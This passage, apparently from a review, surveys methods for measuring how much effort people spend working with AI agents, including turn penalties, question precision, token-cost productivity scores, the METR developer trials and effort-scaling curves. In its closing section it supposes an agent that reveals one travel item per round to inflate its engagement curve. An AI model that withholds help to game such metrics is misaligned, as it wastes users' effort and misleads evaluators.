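A panel of three language models scores success as 1 or 0. An agent that books the right car with one unnecessary tool call and two unnecessary turns scores 0.88 (for the tool call) × 0.78 × 0.78 (for the turns), or about 0.54. In one airport pickup, the agent asked for the same address three times, even though the user twice told it to handle the matter itself. It used seven unnecessary turns, which alone would reduce a perfect score to 0.18.

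As in PARADISE, the weights come from human judgements. Annotators read pairs of successful conversations on the same task and chose the more efficient one. Han and colleagues fitted the penalties to 320 of these choices. The penalty for an extra turn was about twice that for an extra tool call, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 3.0 times.

They then tested the score on tasks they had not used for fitting. It matched the annotators' choice of conversation in 90.6% of pairs in which the number of extra turns differed. When only the tool calls differed, it matched their choice 50% of the time, no better than chance. A second annotator agreed with the first on 78.3% of these pairs, so people could see a difference that the number of calls did not capture. For example, one agent may check the travel time to several pickup points to find the best one, while another searches five times for a restaurant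 whose address it already has.

Even for turns, the score is reliable only when the difference is large. It was right in all 41 pairs that differed by more than three turns, but in only 7 of the 12 that differed by one to three. This makes it good for detecting an agent that keeps repeating itself, but much less reliable for comparing two reasonable agents.

The score did change how models ranked. Of the 24 models tested, the one with the highest success rate, 87.4%, came tenth on efficiency, mainly because of extra tool calls. But the tool penalty predicted individual judgements poorly, so that ranking is weak evidence of how much work the model would cause a passenger. No passengers took part. The annotators judged efficiency from transcripts, and one person supplied most of the labels. RideWay also counts messages regardless of their length, so an agent could improve its score by combining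 five questions in one message.

### Which questions were necessary

Turn counts treat a necessary question and a pointless one alike. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know what the agent could not have found out by itself. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks that an agent could do alone, in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify, and changes them so that the agent needs the user. Some requests become ambiguous, some become impossible as stated, and some tasks include a step that needs the user's approval. The simulated user has a list of the missing answers and deflects any other question, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself.

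With that list, two measures are possible:

recall = necessary questions asked ÷ all necessary questions

precision = necessary questions asked ÷ all questions asked

Imagine that the Myrtle Beach traveller asks an agent to book "the same motel as last time". The agent needs four answers from her. She stayed at two motels last year, so it has to ask which one she means. The motel is full on the first night, the price has gone up, and the deposit is non-refundable, so it has to ask about each of these too. Three agents might behave as follows:

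| Agent | Questions asked | Necessary ones among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Hasty | 1 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| Exhausting | 20 | 4 | 100% | 20% |

Although the hasty agent has perfect precision, it will probably book the wrong thing. The exhausting agent finds out everything but makes the traveller answer 16 questions it should never have asked.

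Chen and colleagues include only recall in their headline score. An agent must complete the task and ask every necessary question. They don't penalize extra questions because a question can be sensible without being on the list. This is fair to the agents, but one that exhausts the user with questions could still get full marks, because the score doesn't measure how much answering this takes.

The best agent tested, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6% of the 516 tasks. In successful runs, agents asked all the necessary questions (100% recall), and 80–91% of the questions they asked were necessary (precision). In failed runs, recall was 37–40% and precision was 40–47%. The recall gap is partly built in, because the designers removed information that the agent needed to succeed. The precision gap is more informative, because an unnecessary question does not itself cause a failure. Agents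 asked too few questions in some failed runs and too many in others.

### Charging for words during training

Developers can also use a count to shape an agent's behaviour. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward that includes a charge for the text a user has to read and write:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

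A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The constant λ is the penalty per token. It was 0.0001 for editing documents, which vary a lot in length, and 0.0005 for coding and mathematics. A conversation of 2,000 tokens therefore has a penalty of 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The penalty is capped at 1, so it stops growing after 2,000 tokens in a mathematics conversation. Reading a token counts the same as writing one, although typing is usually slower. Other measures weight the two differently.

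Penalizing each reply only for its own tokens would discourage questions, because a question uses tokens before it brings any benefit. Wu and colleagues therefore base a reply's reward on how the conversation continues. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation three times from the same reply, for up to two more turns each time, and the reply receives the average reward of those continuations. If asking which tone an article should have saves two rewrites, the tokens saved outweigh the tokens the question used.

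In the CollabLLM study, 201 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People using it spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model and 15.6% less than those using the instructed one. Conversations averaged about 28 minutes, so a 10% saving is roughly three minutes.

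The instructed model took the most time, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Telling a model to ask more questions can evidently add effort without adding much information. CollabLLM also made some people repeat themselves.

This is better evidence than a simulation because real people saved time and were happier. But it doesn't show that the token penalty was responsible, since CollabLLM's training also rewarded success and interactivity, and the study did not include a version without the penalty. Participants also had to complete at least eight turns, so the study could not show whether a better assistant would have let them finish in fewer.

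### An agent in the user's seat

Studies with hundreds of people are expensive to repeat every time a product changes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead have an agent play the user and measure how much work the agent has to do. They tested terminal programs, which fill a text window and respond mainly to the keyboard.

Their method, Agent-KLM, adapts the 1980 keystroke-level model, which predicts how long a skilled user needs for a task by adding up standard times for key presses, pointing, mental preparation and so on. Agent-KLM keeps the division between thinking and acting but counts what the agent does. Interpretation cost is the number of reasoning tokens the agent produces while working out what to do. Operation cost is the number of keys it presses, with a capital letter counting as two because it needs Shift. Hu and colleagues report the two separately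 because nobody knows how many reasoning tokens equal one key press.

Counting key presses and tokens can reveal differences that a completion score misses. In one comparison, the agent had to append a line to a card using two different programs, and it succeeded in all three attempts with both. It needed 14 key presses and about 1,500 reasoning tokens with the program that confirmed which file it had changed, but 46 key presses and 61,400 tokens with the one that gave no confirmation. Much of that effort went into finding out whether the change had been saved.

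Hu and colleagues tested whether tasks that take the agent more effort also take people more effort. They had six experienced terminal users attempt the same 84 tasks as the agent, spread over 15 programs. They then ranked the tasks by effort for the people and for the agent, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| What they compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
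|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| Human time and agent reasoning tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| Human and agent key presses | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |

The people and the agent had similar overall success rates, at 76.4% and 82.9%, but they often failed on different tasks. Their effort matched more closely, as tasks that took people longer also tended to take the agent more reasoning. This held for five combinations of model and screen format.

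The 0.62 correlation is uncertain because its interval runs from a weak relationship to a strong one. Human time is also only a rough measure of interpretation, since it runs from the first screen until the person submits the task, including all the typing. Part of the correlation may reflect that tasks with more steps take everyone longer.

The participants also worked at very different speeds. One averaged 206 seconds per task and another 32, although all six had more than five years of programming experience. An agent's token count is a single figure for each task, so it can't reflect these differences between users. Agent-KLM is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for estimating how much effort a particular user will need. It also measures the work of operating a program, and nobody has shown that it predicts the effort of working with a conversational agent.

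### Short messages and unasked questions

Suppose the agent asks the Myrtle Beach traveller whether to pay the non-refundable deposit. She reads reviews for twenty minutes, phones her sister and types "yes". A turn count records one turn, and a token count records the question and her one-word answer. Elapsed time includes the reading and the phone call, but it would also include a lunch break.

Olsen and Wood had the same problem with robots and divided interaction time into four parts. The person has to monitor the robots and choose one, recall what that robot was doing, work out what it should do next, and give the command. In their experience, giving the command took a minor part of the total time, yet keystrokes measure only that part. To infer the rest, they gave people more robots than they could manage, counted how many were active on average, and divided the average time a robot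 stayed active per command by that number. If robots stay active for ten minutes per command and a person keeps four going, each robot must take up about two and a half minutes of attention. This works well for comparing two interfaces, but Olsen and Wood did not claim that the time is exact.

Low counts can also come from an agent that guesses. When Chen and colleagues told their simulated user to refuse all questions, an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of tasks. When its instructions included the missing information from the start, it completed 78.1%. Guessing is riskier in these tasks than in everyday requests, where the obvious guess is often right, because the designers made sure that the agent was missing something important.

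CollabLLM shows how hard it is to train a model to ask for clarification only when it needs to. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong guess inconveniences the user compared with an unnecessary question. Someone who wants a restaurant suggestion may prefer a guess, but most people would rather answer a question than risk a non-refundable deposit.

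## Scoring the quality of the result against the cost of the interaction

An agent can keep its token count low by guessing, so a low count is good only if the result is also good. Evaluators can account for this by combining quality and cost in one score, as PARADISE did for telephone systems. In September 2026, Imai and colleagues proposed such a score for work with AI agents. They define productivity as the quality of the result relative to the cost of the interaction, much as economists compare output with input.

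### Computing the score

Cost is a weighted count of tokens:

cost = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

The user's tokens stand for the effort of writing messages, and the agent's tokens stand for the user's effort of reading the replies. Agent tokens count half as much because people usually read faster than they write.

Suppose two people each plan a trip with an agent, and the cost of an interaction is the number of tokens the person writes plus half the number they receive. The first person writes 300 tokens and receives 2,000, for a cost of 300 + 1,000 = 1,300. The second writes 1,500 and receives 9,000, for a cost of 1,500 + 4,500 = 6,000.

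Quality is on a scale from 1 to 5, so it cannot be compared directly with thousands of tokens. Imai and colleagues therefore standardize both within each task, as PARADISE does. Writing *z* for a standardized value, the score is

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

If travel sessions cost 2,960 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2,760, the two sessions have standardized costs of −0.6 and +1.1. If both plans have a standardized quality of +0.5, the first session scores 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1 and the second scores 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6. Imai and colleagues call sessions like the first productive successes and sessions like the second costly successes.

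Walker and colleagues estimated the weights in PARADISE from callers' satisfaction. Imai and colleagues instead give quality and cost equal weight, so one standard deviation of quality counts as much as one standard deviation of cost.

The score is also relative to the other sessions on the same task. The scores always average 0, so if a new version of an agent doubled the length of every session, scores computed from the new sessions alone would not change. To compare two versions, an evaluator has to standardize their sessions together.

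### The sessions and the judge

Imai and colleagues used 228 Collaborative Gym sessions with real people: 112 on travel planning, 69 on data analysis and 47 on related-work sections. Their main analyses cover the 184 that produced a result. They also collected 42 new sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to study a large set of real ChatGPT conversations. Each student had to form a hypothesis, test it in Python, and submit a chart with the code and a short interpretation.

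A language model judged the results against a written rubric for each task. A travel plan gets 5 if it names the flights, hotels, restaurants and sights for every day, respects the user's preferences and has no obvious errors. A plan that covers every day but leaves some meals or sights blank gets 3.

To check the judge, two of the researchers scored 60 of the Collaborative Gym results and all 42 visualizations themselves. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.68 for Collaborative Gym and 0.74 for the visualizations. The two researchers' scores correlated with each other at 0.81, somewhat more closely than with the judge's.

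This check does not show that the rubrics capture what users wanted. In Collaborative Gym, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.14 with users' ratings of the outcome. Users may have missed faults in the results, but the judge also lacked information. For a travel plan, it saw the original request and the final plan, but not the conversation in between. If the Myrtle Beach traveller decided halfway through to go to the mountains instead, an excellent mountain itinerary could get a 1, the score for plans unrelated to the requested destination.

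### Similar results at very different costs

Sessions that produced top-rated travel plans used between 854 and 60,324 tokens, a factor of about 70. In all four tasks, sessions with the same rating often differed in token use by a factor of 10 to 100. The same pattern appeared when Imai and colleagues grouped the sessions by users' own ratings instead of the judge's. This is their best-supported result, because it does not depend on how the final score weights quality and token use.

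However, the factor of 70 is the difference between the two most extreme sessions, and the agent may not be responsible for all of it. A week in three cities takes more planning than a weekend in one. RideWay allows for this by subtracting the turns a competent person needed for the same request, while Imai and colleagues compare each session with travel planning as a whole. Under their score, an agent that received harder trips would look less productive. Two plans that score 5 may also differ in quality, since the scale has only five steps.

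### When longer sessions go with better results

The relationship between quality and cost depended on the task:

| Task | Rank correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Related-work section | +0.55 |
| Travel planning | +0.27 |
| Data analysis | −0.13 |
| Visualization | −0.48 |

People who interacted more with the agent tended to get better related-work sections but worse visualizations. Imai and colleagues suggest that writing about the literature benefits from repeated refinement, whereas in a good visualization session the user and agent settle quickly on a hypothesis and a chart. Extra messages during visualization may therefore indicate debugging or confusion.

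No single rule about length would suit both tasks. Deducting points for every extra message would penalize agents for the exchanges that accompany better related-work sections. Rewarding long sessions, as a company does when it treats time spent as success, could give an agent points because a student was struggling with a chart.

These correlations do not show that longer sessions cause better or worse results. A demanding researcher may write more messages and also insist on a better text, and a student who is new to Python may need more help and still produce a weaker chart. Besides having a different task from the other sessions, the visualization sessions used a newer model and a chat window instead of a shared workspace.

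The productivity score does not fully solve this problem, because it subtracts cost at the same rate in every task. If *r* is the correlation between quality and cost, the correlation between productivity and quality is

√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

Treating the reported rank correlations as ordinary ones gives about 0.86 for visualization but only 0.47 for related work. The most productive related-work sessions therefore often don't produce the best text, because good sections tend to lose points for session length. This penalty is fair if the writers could have produced the same text faster, but not if the extra exchanges made the text good.

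Imai and colleagues say that the score should not be read as a reason to minimize interaction, and that the measure of quality has to fit the purpose. In education, for example, they suggest measuring what students remember or can later solve alone.

### Whether users' ratings reflect the cost

It would be simpler to ask users how productive a session was. If their ratings reflected productivity, people should give lower ratings to costlier sessions when the results are equally good. Imai and colleagues tested this with partial correlations, which relate cost to each rating while holding the judge's quality score constant:

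| Rating | Sessions | Correlation with cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Gym: satisfaction | 184 | −0.24 |
| Collaborative Gym: quality of the outcome | 155 | −0.04 |
| Collaborative Gym: communication | 41 | −0.14 |
| Visualization: speed | 42 | −0.07 |
| Visualization: effectiveness | 42 | +0.13 |
| Visualization: confidence in the result | 42 | +0.41 |

Only the correlations for satisfaction and confidence were statistically significant. People were less satisfied after sessions with a higher interaction cost, but students were more confident in their results. Two studies of the same agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions about long sessions, depending on whether they measured satisfaction or confidence.

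Imai and colleagues suggest that people may see their effort as an investment. But a student who questioned the agent several times about a chart may also have had good reason to trust it, and the rubric does not measure how well the student understood the analysis.

The other four ratings had no clear relationship with cost. Three of them come from only 41 or 42 sessions, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.3.

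None of the six ratings correlated strongly with the judge's quality score either (−0.09 to +0.14). If an evaluator set the weights from satisfaction, as in PARADISE, nearly all the weight would probably go to cost rather than quality. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for this productivity score, though they may still contain information about quality that the judge's rubric misses.

### Developers who believed they were faster

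People can also misjudge how much time an AI tool saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomized trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task.

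One task was to fix a program that split text into sentences but treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected to need an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

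They adjusted this for the difficulty of the tasks. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take long. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

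Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier. A developer might reasonably prefer a slower task that is less tiring, so time alone is not a complete measure of user effort either.

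The result applies to experienced people working on large projects they knew very well, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 95% interval for the extra time was wide, from 2% to 39%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between belief and measurement is more relevant to today's agents than the slowdown.

### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The estimate for the 47 new developers was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

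METR considers these figures weak evidence and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

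Time had become harder to measure. The trial required a single time for each task, but some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. When developers split their attention between several agents, their time is hard to divide between the tasks.

METR has tried two cheaper methods. In a research note, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate time savings from coding session transcripts. In a check on 34 samples, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates. The method is therefore too imprecise to show whether an agent made a particular task 20% faster or slower.

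METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The two estimates can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, although the project hardly needs one. The productivity score doesn't account for whether a task was worth doing, because it compares sessions within the same task.

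These are still self-reports, and METR suspects that some are too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Do agents in productive sessions ask more?

Imai and colleagues also compared the 59 sessions with the highest productivity scores with the 59 that had the lowest. GPT-5.1 labelled each message, marking as "probing" those with a question that clarifies or redirects the work. Agents probed in 44% of their turns in the productive sessions and 27% in the unproductive ones. Imai and colleagues conclude that agents should clarify more at the start, so that users have less to repair later.

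However, agents asked the same number of these questions in both groups, 1.81 per session on average. The productive sessions had about half as many turns, so the questions made up a larger share of them. Two questions in four turns is a probing rate of 50%, while two questions in eight turns is a rate of 25%. The score favours short sessions because it subtracts tokens, so productive sessions would tend to have a higher probing rate even if the questions had no effect.

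The evidence on timing has a similar weakness. In the first 30% of the session, agents probed in 48% of turns in productive sessions and 31% in unproductive ones. But the first 30% of a short session contains fewer turns, so if agents usually ask their questions at the beginning, those questions will take up a larger share of those turns.

Some sessions may still have been short because the agent asked good questions. Probing rates were related to productivity in related-work writing (0.35) and travel planning (0.24), where users often have unstated preferences, but not in data analysis or visualization. Imai and colleagues recommend an experiment that could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to agents that do or don't ask questions early. The CollabLLM study gives a reason for caution, since the assistant instructed to ask clarifying questions took users the most time.

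Users made 0.83 repairs per session in the unproductive group and 0.22 in the productive group. But each repair adds tokens for the user to write and usually a new reply to read, which raises the cost and lowers the score. Repairs would therefore be associated with low productivity even if users hardly minded making them.

Rates per turn are more informative because they account for session length. Users made about eight repairs per 100 turns in unproductive sessions and four in productive ones, so longer sessions alone do not explain the difference in repairs. User clarifications were about equally common per turn in both groups.

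### How much the weights matter

Imai and colleagues count agent tokens at half the weight of user tokens because reading is faster than writing, but they did not measure either speed in their sessions. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* notes that researchers long put silent reading at about 300 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of speech. That would justify a weight of one half if users dictated their messages and read every reply in full. Typing is usually slower than speaking, and many people skim long replies.

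To test whether the choice of agent weight mattered, Imai and colleagues recalculated the scores with weights from 0.5 to 2.0. The resulting session rankings correlated at 0.77 to 1.00 in Collaborative Gym and 0.93 to 1.00 in the visualization study. They also replaced the weighted count with other cost measures, such as user tokens alone or the number of turns. All the rankings then correlated at 0.70 or more in Collaborative Gym and 0.91 or more in the visualization study.

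These correlations are partly due to the quality ratings that every version of the score shares. Two versions would correlate at 0.5 even if their costs were unrelated to each other and to quality. Versions that correlate at 0.70 can therefore still disagree substantially about which sessions were productive.

The Collaborative Gym figures are also hard to reconcile. Counting only agent tokens gave a ranking that correlated at 0.96 with the original, but raising the agent weight to 2.0, a smaller change, gave a much lower correlation.

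The 0.96 suggests that the cost depends mainly on how much the agent writes. In the invented example, the agent's text accounts for 1,000 of the first session's 1,300 tokens and 4,500 of the second's 6,000. A long reply that the user ignores would therefore lower the score more than a short correction that takes her several minutes to work out. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that tokens do not directly measure attention, frustration or the effort of checking an answer.

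The balance between quality and cost may matter more than the weight on agent tokens. Imai and colleagues say they varied this balance, but their appendix reports only changes to the cost measure. Suppose one travel-planning session has a standardized quality of +0.2 and a cost of −0.6, and another has a quality of +1.5 and a cost of +0.5. With equal weights, subtracting cost from quality gives the first session 0.8 and the second 1.0. If cost counts double, the first scores 1.4 and the second 0.5. Someone planning an ordinary weekend might prefer the first session, while someone planning a honeymoon might prefer the second.

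An evaluator can avoid this choice by fixing the quality and comparing only the time or effort needed to reach it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

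The pilot compared two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI. The method also needs a result that people can measure on an agreed scale, such as a program's running time. For a travel plan or a related-work section, the evaluator would first have to decide which results count as equally good.

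## Tracking how value grows as the user puts in more effort

Comparing how much effort people need to reach the same result requires knowing how good the work was at each point in the session. A productivity score doesn't show this, because it combines one quality rating with one total for effort. Two travellers might end with equally good plans after 3,000 tokens each, although one had her plan after the second message and the other only after the last. Shen and colleagues propose plotting the value of the work against the user's effort, round by round. They call this collaborative effort scaling, after the scaling laws of machine learning, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

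### Drawing the curve

A round begins when the user writes something. The agent then searches, plans or revises a draft, and the round ends when it hands the work back to the user. After each round, the evaluator plots the user's effort so far on the horizontal axis and the utility on the vertical axis.

Evaluators can choose how to measure user effort and utility. Effort could be the number of rounds the user leads or the number of tokens she has to read. Shen and colleagues also suggest looking at what users write, since a vague reply to a specific error may mean the agent's output was too hard to check. Utility could be the score of the current draft, or could include useful steps that leave the draft unchanged, such as a correct answer to a question.

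Shen and colleagues want value to keep rising as the user puts in more effort, which they call interaction sustainability. They also want the user to stay long enough to benefit when the task needs it, which they call maximum usability. They divide each session at the first substantial draft and focus mostly on what follows, because they expect most people to stay at least until they get a draft.

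### Three measures from one session

Suppose the Myrtle Beach traveller plans her trip in six rounds. After each round, a checker scores the current plan from 0 to 1, and a language model rates the agent's progress from 1 to 5. The plan's score starts at 0 and stays the same after any round without a new draft.

| Round | What the agent does | Plan score | Progress rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how quiet the hotel should be | 0 | 3 |
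| 2 | Asks whether she will have a car | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Writes a first draft | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Finds a hotel away from the main road | 0.7 | 5 |
| 5 | Explains why it chose that hotel | 0.7 | 4 |
| 6 | Adds a restaurant she cannot afford | 0.6 | 2 |

Two of the measures need only the plan scores:

overall utility = best score = 0.7

refinement gain = best score − score of the first draft = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

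The third describes what an impatient user would lose by leaving early:

usability drop = score when she would leave − final score

The evaluator averages each measure over all the tasks.

The simulated user stays until the session ends, and the evaluator then works out when an impatient user would have given up. According to the appendix, a language model reads the user's message, the agent's response and the user's next message. It gives a 1 if the agent made no progress or moved backwards, a 3 if progress stayed at the same level, and a 5 for excellent progress. The impatient user would have left once the agent had failed to make satisfactory progress for a set number of rounds, called the tolerance.

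Shen and colleagues report neither the tolerance nor the lowest rating that counts as satisfactory, and either can change the result. Suppose the traveller leaves after two unsatisfactory rounds in a row. If a round must be rated at least 4 to be satisfactory, she leaves after round 2 without a plan, and the drop is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. If a 3 is enough, she stays to the end and the drop is 0.

### The travel-planning experiment

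Shen and colleagues tested these measures in the Collaborative Gym environment, with GPT-4o simulating the traveller. A session ended when either side considered the task finished, or after 30 rounds. They measured effort as the number of rounds. Utility was the average of two pass rates from TravelPlanner's checker, one for common sense and one for the traveller's constraints.

The experiments used four models with two planning strategies. A one-stage agent chooses its next action directly, with writing to the user as one option. A two-stage agent first decides whether to write to the user, work on the task or wait, then chooses the specific action. Each model also planned trips alone as a baseline. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are more useful for testing the measures than for judging current agents.

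| Model and strategy | Alone | First draft | Final plan | Best plan | Refinement gain | Usability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one-stage | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.037 | −20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-stage | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.034 | −34.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one-stage | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.054 | −29.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two-stage | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.687 | 0.040 | −33.7% |
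| GPT-4o, one-stage | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 | 0.024 | −20.8% |
| GPT-4o, two-stage | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 | 0.047 | −39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one-stage | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.036 | −18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two-stage | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.539 | 0.025 | −30.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4's results are the best argument for looking at the whole curve. Its best plans scored almost the same with both strategies (0.680 and 0.681), but an impatient user would have lost 20.6% of the final score with the one-stage agent and 34.9% with the two-stage agent. The one-stage agent reached a good plan sooner, which a score for the finished plan would not show.

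All the agents improved at first and levelled off after about five rounds. They may have been unable to use further input, but the simulated traveller may also have had little left to say. Its instructions describe it as a "lazy" user who gives one piece of information at a time. In the one example that Shen and colleagues print in full, the traveller has four pieces of information: two people are travelling, they want to visit two cities in New York, they like Mexican and Indian food, and they have $6,300 to spend. The agent's task description already contains all four. A real traveller might think of new wishes on seeing the first draft, and the framework is meant to capture that kind of change. Shen and colleagues recommend that future simulations give users private knowledge that no model could access.

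GPT-4o's final plans scored lower when it worked with a partner (0.479 and 0.492) than when it worked alone (0.518). Shen and colleagues concluded from the event logs that the collaborative agents were more likely to get stuck repeating actions. They drew the same conclusion about Llama 3.1, although its final plans scored slightly higher than its baseline.

GPT-4o's problem was probably unfinished plans rather than bad ones. When Shao and colleagues ran the two-stage GPT-4o agent in the same environment, the plans it delivered scored 0.667 on average, compared with 0.591 for GPT-4o alone. But it delivered a plan in only 73.5% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for GPT-4o alone. Counting each missing plan as 0 gives averages of 0.490 (0.735 × 0.667) and 0.516 (0.873 × 0.591), almost exactly the figures in the table. A curve that averages all tasks can therefore look low because some sessions never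 produced a plan, even if the other plans were good.

### A gain when the plan gets worse

Refinement gain cannot be negative, because the evaluator picks the best of all the drafts, including the first. With two-stage Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average plan score fell from 0.647 for the first draft to 0.637 for the final plan, but the refinement gain was +0.040. In five of the table's eight rows, the final plan scored 0.002 to 0.016 lower than the first draft, while the reported gains were 0.024 to 0.047.

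The traveller benefits from the best draft only if she recognises it and stops there or returns to it later. Otherwise she is left with the final plan. Scoring a session by its best draft also favours long sessions, because even if an agent rewrote a plan at random, the best of ten versions would usually score higher than the best of two. This scoring is unfair to the baseline agent, which works alone and submits only one plan. Two-stage GPT-4o beats its baseline on its best plan (0.544 against 0.518) but not on its final plan.

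A poor first draft also leaves more room for a gain. One-stage Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest refinement gain in the experiment, but both its first drafts and its final plans were the worst. Reporting the final score minus the first would show whether the user's final plan was better than the first draft. In the invented session, that difference is 0.1, half the refinement gain.

### Leaving before the first draft

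All four models had a larger usability drop with the two-stage strategy. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude Sonnet 4 collaborated less efficiently when it used two stages. But part of the difference may arise because the score stays at 0 until the first draft. A user who leaves before then loses the full value of the final plan, even if the agent was asking questions that would have improved it.

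A careful question can also get a low progress rating because it doesn't change the plan. The language model may rate a useful question higher, but the published averages do not show how often it did, or how many of the impatient users would have left before seeing a draft. An agent that asks clarifying questions early, as Imai and colleagues recommend, could therefore have a larger drop than one that guesses.

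The drop also depends on how good the final plan is. One-stage Llama 3.1 had the smallest drop, but an impatient user would have left with a plan worth 0.406 on average, compared with 0.534 for one-stage Claude Sonnet 4. Llama's final plans were worse, so its scores had less room to fall. An agent that never produced a plan would have a drop of 0, so evaluators should also report the score at the moment the user would leave.

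### Rounds as a measure of effort

Shen and colleagues criticise interaction counts but deliberately used one here as a simplification. A round can involve as much unseen work as a turn, and by their definition it can contain no user action.

They also counted tokens. With the one-stage strategy, the simulated traveller wrote an average of 541 tokens with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5,128 with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's plans were worse. Switching Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the two-stage strategy reduced the traveller's writing from 4,386 tokens to 1,914 but increased the agent's output from 4,540 to 11,424.

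For each model, plans scored best when the ratio of agent tokens to user tokens was in a middle range. Shen and colleagues call this range a sweet spot and suggest that designers adjust collaboration to suit the model. But the ratio may not be what causes the difference in scores. If an agent ignores its user, she has to repeat herself, which lowers both the ratio and the quality of the plan.

A later measure corrects a message count for the difficulty of the task. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded coding sessions with new agents and a simulated version of the original user. Citing Shen and colleagues on user effort, they calculate

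adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

Neither count includes the opening request. Suppose the real user sent five messages. An agent that meets every goal after five messages scores 1 × 6 ÷ 6 = 1. An agent that meets 60% of the goals after two messages scores 0.6 × 6 ÷ 3 = 1.2. Unlike RideWay's score, this one rises when the user needs fewer messages than in the original session, so a short session can offset unfinished work.

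### When more engagement is useful

An agent that could write the complete Myrtle Beach plan immediately might instead reveal one hotel, restaurant or sight per round. Its curve would rise steadily, and its refinement gain would be large. The traveller would be better off with an agent that gave her the same plan in the first round, even though that agent's curve would be flat from then on.

Shen and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they want agents to sustain engagement only when the task needs it. But none of their three formulas measures whether the task needs it. Evaluators could compare agents' scores at the same level of user effort, or compare how much effort users need to reach the same score with each agent. Either comparison would expose the agent that holds back its suggestions.

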